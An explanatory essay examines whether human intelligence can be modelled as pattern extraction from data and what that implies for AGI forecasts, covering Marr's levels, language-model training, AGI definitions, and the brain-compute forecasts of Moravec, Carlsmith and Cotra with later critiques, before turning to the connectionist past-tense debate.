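# Whether human intelligence can be modelled as data processing, and what this implies for forecasts of artificial general intelligence

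## What it means to model intelligence as data processing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Many forecasts of when AGI will arrive assume, roughly, that human thinking is fundamentally the extraction of patterns from large amounts of data. Machines also extract patterns from data, so on this view a machine with enough data and computing power will come to think as well as a person.

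Technology leaders have expressed parts of this view. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the brain "a biological computer" in a June 2025 speech at the University of Toronto and asked why a digital computer could not do the same things, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2024 that humanity had found an algorithm that could learn "any distribution of data", or the rules behind any body of data, and that it improves with more data and computing. He thought superintelligence could arrive "in a few thousand days", according to The Decoder.

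Sutskever's remark is about what the brain is, and Altman's is about what an algorithm can do. Neither man claimed there that people learn the way the algorithm does, yet a forecast that starts from the human mind depends on that claim. Three claims are involved. The computational view is that thinking is some form of computation. The stronger pattern-extraction view is that human intelligence consists mainly of general-purpose learning of regularities from large amounts of data. The scaling claim is that present machine-learning methods will reach AGI if given more data and computing power, whether or not they work as the mind does.

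Someone can accept the computational view and reject the other two, as *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) does. It accepts that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle but rejects the belief that the only obstacle is a shortage of data, model capacity and task variety. It argues that researchers lack a theory, and although it does not propose one, it offers definitions and arguments that a later theory might use. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) interprets Felin and Holweg as holding a similar mix of views, in which a purely statistical approximation of reasoning is not reasoning but cognition may still be some other kind of computation.

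A machine might also reach human performance without learning the way people do. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, observes that models need far more data than a person does to learn a skill, and asks whether this matters commercially. Many office tasks are common enough that a company can cover them with training examples, pay for the training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. The essay does not predict AGI on these grounds, and its author would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than now, but the reasoning shows how the scaling claim could come true even if people learn quite differently. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would call the result functional AGI, which replicates what the brain does across many tasks, but not structural AGI, which replicates how the brain is organised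 or finds an equivalent design.

The same essay also suggests how the pattern-extraction view could be true and the scaling claim false. Its author suspects that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". If so, people could still learn entirely from patterns, but with learning goals and settings that evolution provided and engineers have yet to find. Adding data to present models would then not close the gap.

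Of these claims, only the pattern-extraction view depends on another. Learning regularities from data is a kind of computation, so if the computational view is false, the pattern-extraction view is too. The scaling claim could still be true, at least in principle, because AGI is defined by performance, and a computer might match the performance of something that is not a computer. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject this possibility, arguing that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems its builders would have to model.

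The inference from brains to computers usually relies on functionalism, the philosophical view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing and avoidance, a description that doesn't require nerve cells. Philosophers dispute this view, especially when it is applied to conscious experience. A forecast of AGI can rest on the weaker assumption that machines can do what people do, whether or not they have mental states.

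### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that researchers can study any information-processing system at three levels, and his scheme helps to locate the three claims. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to both minds and machines. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure, including the representations the system uses and the steps it takes. The implementation level concerns the physical machinery. A cash register, one of Marr's examples, solves the problem of addition, and a shopper knows things about that problem without opening the machine, such as that the order of the items doesn't affect the total. Two registers may add by different procedures, and either procedure can run on gears or on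 chips.

Marr's computational level is easily confused with the computational view. The level describes only the problem, whereas the view is that some procedure turns inputs into thoughts and actions, which places it at Marr's algorithmic level. (*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, renames the computational level "behavioural" to avoid a similar clash.) The pattern-extraction view covers both levels, since it holds that the problem is to find regularities and that the procedure is general-purpose learning. The scaling claim compares people and machines only at the computational level, by the problems they can solve. None of the three concerns the implementation level, though some forecasters use that level to guess how much computing the procedure takes, by counting neurons or synapses.

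If two systems match at one level of description, that is only weak evidence that they match at the level below. Cognitive scientists had long taken certain human abilities as signs that the mind manipulates symbols by rules, somewhat as in grammar or logic. Neural networks now show similar behaviour. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that this undermines much of the evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level, though symbolic descriptions may remain useful at the computational level. By the same reasoning, a language model may solve the same problem as a person in a different way.

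The bottom level can also be more than a detail. *From cacophony to hierarchy* splits it into three: the causal structure of the device, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling with its surroundings. A theorist who thinks that intelligence needs a body will look there for what a data-processing model leaves out.

### How engineers make a language model

Most current arguments about scaling are about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains plainly how they are trained. A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple units. Its parameters are the strengths of the connections between the units, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion.

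Training begins with text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network receives a stretch of text without its last token and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After Mitchell's example, "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. An algorithm named back-propagation works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. A separate program then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Over a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the adjustments push down the average prediction error

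$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the network gives. A network that put probability 1 on every correct token would have an error of zero. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that give this error from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They predict $L$, and how far a lower $L$ amounts to more intelligence is a further question.

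In Marr's terms, next-token prediction is the problem the model is trained to solve, and it affects what the model does. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. The experiment shows how an analyst can predict a system's errors from the problem it was built to solve, without knowing its inner workings, though the figures are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

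Learning to predict text is only the first stage of training. To turn the network into a useful assistant, companies have workers compare its responses and pick the best, then train it further on those preferences. In reinforcement learning more broadly, a system learns from rewards for the results of its actions, without examples to copy. In the process that *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes for mathematics and programming tasks, the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts, a checker finds the good ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. This works only if the model already has some chance of finding a correct solution, so companies also pay experts in each field to produce worked examples.

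The essay treats all this as a way to manufacture data. If that is right, reinforcement learning fits easily into the pattern-extraction picture, because the model still learns to predict good sequences, some of which it produced itself. One could object that the checker adds verdicts on new attempts, which no collection of human text contained.

A model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed after training. The model can still learn a rule from a few examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning, but it does not retain the rule once the input is gone. Continual learning means retaining what is learned from new experience without losing old skills.

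### What counts as intelligence, and as AGI

Mitchell recounts that when the field took shape in the 1950s, John McCarthy wanted to call it "artificial intelligence", while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell argued for "complex information processing". She thinks McCarthy's label has done harm, because it leads people to picture each system as an individual mind and to give it tests designed for humans, who have not memorised large portions of the internet. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls these systems "alien intelligence". The linguist Emily Bender goes further, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near at hand.

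The definition of intelligence matters because it can settle in advance questions that evidence was supposed to decide. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including the ability to predict and the efficiency of learning, and prefers prediction combined with the ability to benefit from it. Anyone who defines intelligence as prediction has largely accepted the pattern-extraction view before examining any evidence from children or brains. Under the learning-efficiency definition, a model that needs enormous amounts of data counts as less intelligent, however well it performs afterwards.

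Definitions of AGI have the same effect on dates. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human test performance, each worth 10%, and counts a system as AGI at 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

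A system with full marks on nine of the abilities but still zero on memory storage would score 90%. It would not be AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it until the memory problem was solved. It might still outperform people at most paid work if companies could train it for each job beforehand, and under the charter's definition, AGI would arrive on the day it did so.

A similar disagreement followed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said people might look back and conclude that AGI arrived at about this time, perhaps with this model. Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". A *Nature* commentary by four academics, presented in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*,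 defends the claim that AGI already exists, and it also begins by clarifying the concept.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of AGI definition to assess a simplified version of the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on human psychological testing or learning efficiency. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results are illustrative rather than a measurement.

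Survey forecasts differ by decades for related reasons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters still disagree substantially even when they share a definition.

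### The inference under test

Written out in steps, the forecast that starts from the human mind looks like this:

1. People are intelligent because they process data in a certain way, mainly by extracting regularities from large amounts of it.
2. Machines can process data in the same way, and at sufficient scale they will match human intelligence.
3. Forecasters can put a date on that scale.
4. So AGI will arrive at about that date.

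The first premise, the pattern-extraction view, is a claim about people. Experiments with infants and children are relevant to it, as are counts of how much data a person takes in and the debate between rival theories in cognitive science.

The second premise faces two kinds of challenge. Some philosophers and mathematicians argue that no amount of scale could be enough, regardless of benchmark results. Others ask what machines actually do, which requires comparing people and models on the same tasks, studying recordings of brain activity, and examining cases where a system may have discovered something that was not already in its data.

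The evidence for the third premise is estimates of the brain's computing power, along with trends in hardware prices and in the money available to buy hardware. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts an early forecast of this kind, made by Good in 1970. He took an estimate of about $10^{12}$ neurons in the brain, assumed that components would keep shrinking, and projected an intelligent machine for 1993, give or take ten years. No such machine appeared in that window, though the miss alone does not show which premise was wrong.

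Refuting the first premise would break this inference, but its conclusion could still be true, because the scaling claim could be true on its own. The forecaster would then have to base the date on something other than the brain. Sarma and colleagues count trends in computing, investment and scaling laws among the inputs with real predictive value, and none of these requires a theory of how people think.

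## Forecasts derived from theories of the mind and brain

Since the 1950s, forecasters have used theories of the mind to predict when machines will become intelligent. Herbert Simon based his forecasts on a theory of how people think. Later forecasters have mostly estimated how much computing a brain does, or how much computing it took to produce one, without specifying how thinking works.

### Simon and symbol processing

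Simon and his colleague Allen Newell held that people solve problems by manipulating symbols according to rules. The solver represents the situation in symbols, considers possible moves, and uses rules of thumb, or heuristics, to avoid searching through all of them. A computer can do this too. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program they wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw, could prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic.

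Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in a November 1957 talk, which he and Newell published in 1958. He said a computer would become world chess champion (unless the rules barred it from competing), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also said most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. In 1965 he went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

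The predictions for 1967 and 1985 were not met by those dates. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the first deadline. It won by examining about 200 million positions a second, whereas in Simon's theory people consider a few promising moves.

Simon's version of the computational view did not depend on the pattern-extraction view, since the Logic Theorist didn't learn from large amounts of data. His theory described how a program might solve a problem, but not how long people would take to write programs for everything humans can do, so it gave no basis for his ten-year and twenty-year forecasts. The failure of those forecasts is therefore weak evidence against the idea that thinking is computation. It is stronger evidence against the assumption that methods that worked in logic would soon work for perception, language and common sense,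 where researchers struggled to write down the rules.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and the brain's computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated how many calculations a brain performs per second, then extended the trend in computer hardware to predict when computers would match that rate. Moravec started from the retina. He assumed that it detects edges and motion, which a computer could do with about $10^9$ calculations per second, and in his 1988 book *Mind Children* he scaled this up to roughly $10^{13}$ for the whole brain. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written partly as an invented dialogue, Moravec projects strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), put the brain at about $10^{16}$ calculations per second. He expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in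 which judges try to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation.

Moravec's date has passed, though Kurzweil's is still ahead. A supercomputer passed $10^{15}$ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) in 2008, a hundred times Moravec's figure for the brain, but strong AI did not follow in 2010, because a computer also needs a program. Carlsmith (2020) points out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that both men knew this. Moravec nevertheless thought that computer power determined the pace of progress.

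Machine learning makes the objection more precise, because training produces the program and takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about $10^{10}$ FLOP to classify a picture and took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as much. A forecast based on the computation needed to run a brain-sized program leaves out most of the computation needed to produce it.

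Moravec and Kurzweil needed to assume only that machines can do what people do. Moravec's forecast for 2010 failed because of an engineering mistake, treating hardware as the bottleneck, and not because of that assumption. He also simplified the biology, since the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to changes in light.

### Carlsmith's four methods

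Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He assumed that a powerful enough computer could do any cognitive task a brain can, and asked how powerful it would need to be. His companion summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares this task to planning a brick bridge by studying an existing one. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many are enough, but not the minimum needed.

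He put most weight on what he called the mechanistic method. A cell contributes to the brain's performance through the signals it sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out much of the cell's chemistry. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between them. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second, then between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model each crossing:

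$$(10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{15}) \times (1 \text{ to } 100) = 10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s}.$$

He thinks learning and signalling other than ordinary firing probably fit within this range, though the amount of computation learning requires is significantly uncertain.

The functional method estimates the brain's computation by scaling up from a part whose work a computer can already approximate. Moravec's retina estimate, scaled to the whole brain, gives $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ calculations per second. Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells need much more computation, and scaling up from them gives $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. A comparison between image classifiers and the visual cortex gives $10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, but two of its inputs are, in Carlsmith's words, "very made-up".

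The limit method uses physics to estimate a ceiling on the computation needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, so an ideal computer running on the brain's roughly 20 watts could perform at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ ordinary FLOP/s. The ceiling isn't strict, because in theory a system can compute while erasing very few bits.

Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly. The method is to compare how fast information moves around a brain and around a computer, then infer the brain's computing power from the computer's. One such comparison suggests $10^{14}$ FLOP/s or less and another suggests $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, but he did not vet either one.

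Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than $10^{21}$. He asked readers to treat all the numbers as tentative, because neuroscientists can't yet reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a behaving animal. In 2020, a chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith stressed that none of this meant human-level AI was near, because someone still had to create the software.

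### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing needed to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model is defined by its impact, so it is not quite the same as AGI, though forecasters often treat the two as roughly equal.

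She could not directly determine how much computation training would take, so she used six estimates from biology, which she called anchors. She based the figures on the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing done by one brain from birth to about age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's FLOP/s, with feedback after about 32 seconds | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
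| Genome | The brain's FLOP/s, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's FLOP/s, with feedback after about 9 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's FLOP/s, with feedback after about a year | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

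The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. Cotra began with $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied by ten, in case machines use computing less efficiently. She then assumed that a model of this kind would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, judging by the usual ratio in existing networks. The training cost follows from

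$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

Here $F$ is the computation the model does per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much as a person does in one second. $P$ is the number of parameters, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples that a model of that size needs, according to trends in earlier models. $H$ is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience the model needs before it is clear whether a change made it better or worse. This is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to run a company. Cotra named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty, and it accounts for the factor of ten million between the short and long anchors.

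For the simpler evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a tiny worm, performing about $10^4$ FLOP/s, and that about $10^{21}$ such creatures were alive at any time. Over roughly $10^{16}$ seconds, this comes to $10^{41}$ FLOP.

The anchors correspond to different theories of where human intelligence comes from. The lifetime anchor implies that nearly all the computationally intensive learning happens after birth, which is close to the pattern-extraction view. The evolution anchor implies that natural selection did the computationally intensive work beforehand, and that engineers would have to repeat it. The genome anchor also attributes intelligence to evolution, but implies that what evolution found was compact. Cotra's weights in effect assign probabilities to these theories, though she also judged each anchor by how well it fitted existing machine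 learning.

All six anchors also assume that training by something like trial and error can, at some scale, produce the hardest human skills. A common objection is that such a system would only imitate reasoning by recognising patterns. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, who was one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, doubted that "true understanding" is clearly different from very good pattern recognition, since people's own reasoning often breaks down in unfamiliar situations. He accepted that the objection might be right, but argued that the forecast would then be too early only if researchers failed to find the missing ideas over several decades.

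### The lifetime calculation

The lifetime anchor tests the pattern-extraction view most directly, and its arithmetic fits on one line. A brain that performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for about a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs

$$10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 10^{9} \text{ s} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is twenty times the lifetime figure, yet GPT-4 fell far short of a well-educated adult's abilities. If Carlsmith's number for the brain is about right, the methods of 2023 produced much less ability per operation than a child's brain does.

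Cotra had expected this, so she set the median for this anchor a thousand times higher, at $10^{27}$ FLOP. She chose the factor of a thousand "somewhat arbitrarily", but she had three reasons for an increase. Existing models needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Human-made devices also tend to cost a thousand to a hundred thousand times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts, by the measures she used. And babies may be born with useful priors, such as an expectation that objects have edges, which a machine would need extra computing to acquire.

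A second adjustment raised the median to about $10^{28}$ FLOP. Cotra reasoned that if a cheap training run could produce transformative AI, some company would already have done it and made a fortune. She therefore ruled out amounts below $10^{23}$ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts between $10^{23}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP.

GPT-4 thus refutes the raw lifetime figure as a forecast for the methods of its day, but not the adjusted figure, which is about 500 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The adjustment also weakens the link to the brain, because it multiplies a biological number by ten thousand for reasons that have little to do with biology, and most of the forecast then depends on those reasons.

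### From required computing to a year

To turn a training cost into a date, Cotra projected three trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year $t$ in which

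$$\frac{C \times 2^{-(t-2020)/a}}{q \times 2^{(t-2020)/h}} \leq S(t),$$

where $C$ is the FLOP required in 2020, $a$ and $h$ are the halving times for algorithms and prices, $q$ is the number of FLOP that a dollar bought in 2020, and $S(t)$ is the budget.

If training requires $10^{33}$ FLOP, the round figure in Scott Alexander's 2022 explanation, *Biological Anchors*, the run would have cost $10^{16}$ dollars in 2020, when a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP. That is far more than anyone could pay. If the FLOP required and the price per FLOP each halve every 2.5 years, the cost falls sixteenfold by 2025, to about $6 \times 10^{14}$ dollars. This is still about $2^{19}$ times a budget of $10^9$ dollars. The ratio of cost to budget halves 1.3 times a year (0.4 from algorithms, 0.4 from prices and 0.5 from increased spending), so the budget covers the cost around 2040.

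Cotra's full model gives a later median, 2052, because she places most of her probability above $10^{33}$ FLOP and limits how long the trends can continue. According to a summary by Epoch AI, the model puts the chance of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid false precision.

### What the forecast got right and wrong

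By 2026, a median around 2050 looked late to many forecasters, including Alexander. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come from more computing and from steady gains in how efficiently companies use it. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were also fairly close, which he finds impressive given the size of the data-centre boom.

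Cotra's main mistake was to underestimate progress in algorithms. Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computing, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of its use, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms contributed a factor of about 3.0 a year to this growth, while they had expected about 1.3.

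Cotra based her low estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. That amount halved every 16 months, equivalent to a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then lowered the rate because she expected progress on a transformative model to be harder than progress on a narrow benchmark. Alexander reports that later research found the opposite pattern, with faster gains on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

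In the simplified calculation above, if algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 and nothing else changes, the date for $10^{33}$ FLOP moves from about 2040 to about 2030. Crox also got 2030 when he put the measured growth rates into Davidson's full model.

Alexander's own test in 2022 did not expose the problem because he changed several of Cotra's assumptions at once and the changes partly cancelled out. He combined faster algorithmic progress with slower price falls and less spending, so the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which made the result look robust. He now notes that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for using single values for such rates instead of ranges that change over time.

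Critics of the retrospective think it is too kind, because Cotra averaged over anchors without good reason to believe that any of them was connected to the answer. Averaging reduces error when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but it doesn't help if the estimates are irrelevant. Alexander replies that the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, gives nearly the same date on its own as the full mixture. He concedes that this may have been luck.

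The critics also dispute Alexander's claim that no change of method has undermined the forecast. Since 2024, companies have improved results by letting models compute for longer before they answer, a method that Cotra's model did not include. Alexander considers this change too small to matter compared with the many orders of magnitude in the forecast. His critics consider it the kind of new method that Yudkowsky had said would undermine such calculations.

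### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejects the approach itself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. His central argument is that brains and machines use computing differently, so forecasters can infer little about how much a machine needs from how much a brain uses. As an analogy, he points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer.

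Counting operations seems more sensible than counting watts, because operations are part of how both brains and computers work. But much of what a brain can do depends on how evolution and experience have wired it, which a count of signals per second leaves out. A computer that performs as many operations as a brain might need a much larger or smaller program to do the same job, depending on what its designers know. Yudkowsky considered that knowledge, which no biological quantity measures, the real bottleneck.

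He also thought AGI would come before 2050, because if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would probably find better ones in the meantime. Alexander grants that the predicted date was basically right, but thinks this is because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected.

Yudkowsky also thought engineers could eventually far exceed the brain's efficiency, because he estimated that it was about a million times below the thermodynamic limit. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* counts this among his mistaken assumptions. If the brain is close to the limit, the amount of computing it does is a better guide to the minimum a machine would need. Engineers would still have to find a program as good as the brain's.

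### How much depends on the brain estimate

Cotra's known errors are mostly about growth rates, but her brain-based numbers could have produced errors just as large. At the growth rates in the simplified calculation, each tenfold change in required FLOP moves the forecast date by about two and a half years. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing per second spans a factor of ten thousand. According to Cotra, a tenfold change in a model's computing per second changes the FLOP needed to train it about a hundredfold, because a larger model also needs more data. Carlsmith's range therefore corresponds to a difference of about 20 years. The choice between the lifetime and evolution anchors moves the date by more than 30 years. If algorithms improve threefold each year, these differences shrink to about 11 and 17 years.

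Cotra may have made an error of this kind in her allowance for machines being less efficient than brains. Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026) reports a comment by David Schneider-Joseph, who observed that much of her evidence compared technology in general with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given almost the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are very weak evidence of how good machine learning was in 2020.

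The horizon is also hard to check. Alexander argues that the shortest horizons are ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are working through those that take hours. He cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests the length of tasks AI systems can complete. But Cotra's horizon is how long a model must wait for useful feedback in training, while METR's is how long the task takes a person. Cotra allowed that skills learned over short horizons might transfer to long tasks. If they did, success on hour-long tasks could instead support her short-horizon anchor.

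Researchers can now measure changes in spending, prices and algorithms, so Crox could correct those parts of the forecasting model. They have no comparable measurement of the total computing that a transformative AI model requires. The revised date of 2030 therefore still depends on an assumed requirement, and better data on these trends will not correct that assumption if the theory behind it is wrong.

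## Rival theories of thinking in cognitive science

Carlsmith and Cotra could count the brain's operations without saying what those operations accomplish. Cognitive scientists have rival theories about that, which describe thinking as learning regularities, manipulating symbols, drawing inferences from a few examples, making predictions, or engaging in skilled bodily activity. Most of these theories are computational, but they differ over how much a thinker must learn from data and how much it must already have.

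### Connectionism and the past tense

Connectionists explain thinking by networks of simple units whose connections change with experience. Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) applied this idea to a part of grammar that psychologists had used as evidence that children learn rules. Young children often start with correct forms such as "came" and "went". Later they also say "comed" or "camed", and if an experimenter uses "rick" as a verb, they say that someone "ricked". Over several years, the correct irregular forms replace the errors. Since children don't hear adults say "comed", the error suggests that they have worked out a rule and applied it too widely.

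Rumelhart and McClelland replied that a system can behave lawfully without containing the law. They compared it to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern comes from balls of wax pressing on one another. Their network has 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's root form and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Each unit stands for a feature of three neighbouring sounds, and a connection runs from every input to every output. An output unit $i$ switches on with probability

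$$P(a_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_j w_{ij} a_j - \theta_i\right)/T}},$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if input unit $j$ is on and 0 if it is off, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection, $\theta_i$ is the unit's threshold and $T$ sets how random the response is. After each verb, the program compares the output with the correct past tense. If a unit stayed off when it should have come on, the program adds 1 to its connections from the active inputs and lowers its threshold by 1. If the unit came on wrongly, the program does the reverse.

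Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to produce the past tenses of English verbs, starting with all its connections at zero. They first ran it ten times through ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran it through the whole set another 190 times. The network did well on the common irregular verbs at first, but most of the new verbs pushed its connections towards the regular ending, and for about twenty rounds it favoured forms like "comed" over "came". Its accuracy on the common irregular verbs then slowly recovered. Children's accuracy rises, falls and rises in the same way, and the network reproduced this pattern without a programmed rule.

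*On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince's long 1988 reply to Rumelhart and McClelland, includes an analysis of the network's performance on 72 regular verbs it hadn't been trained on. The correct past tense was the only strong response for 48 verbs and one strong response among others for 12. Six verbs produced only wrong strong responses, and the other six produced no strong response at all. Rumelhart and McClelland counted 60 successes out of the 66 verbs that drew a response, but Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures out of 72, because an adult doesn't waver between "kid" and "kidded" or fail to give a past tense for "jump". Some of the errors, such as "membled" for "mailed", were also unlike anything a person would say.

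They argued that the network fails because it cannot represent "any verb stem". A person who knows the rule can add the ending to any stem, but the network only links particular sounds to particular sounds, so it can fail on an unfamiliar combination. It also can't distinguish "ring" from "wring", which sound the same but have different past tenses.

Those failures might be only the limits of one small network, since language models now form English past tenses without difficulty. Pinker and Prince's evidence about children is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the network matched children's learning curve for a reason that doesn't apply to them. The network started making errors exactly when its trainers raised the share of regular verbs from 20% to 80%. In records of children's speech, Pinker and Prince found that regular verbs made up about half of the vocabulary at every stage,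 with no jump before the errors began. Plurals follow the same pattern. Only four of the 25 most frequent concrete count nouns in English are irregular, so irregular plurals never dominate a child's experience, yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times before his first "foots".

Pinker and Prince concluded that people memorise irregular past-tense forms and produce regular ones by rule. McClelland and Patterson later objected that a uniform rule should appear suddenly and apply regardless of a verb's sound and meaning, whereas children learn the regular past tense gradually and are sensitive to both. Gradual learning is weak evidence against rules, because Pinker and Prince had already sketched a rule learner whose candidate rules gain strength with each example. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) reviewed the debate after 25 years and found it unclear which side had won, though many language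 researchers had by then adopted the network model's emphasis on statistical structure.

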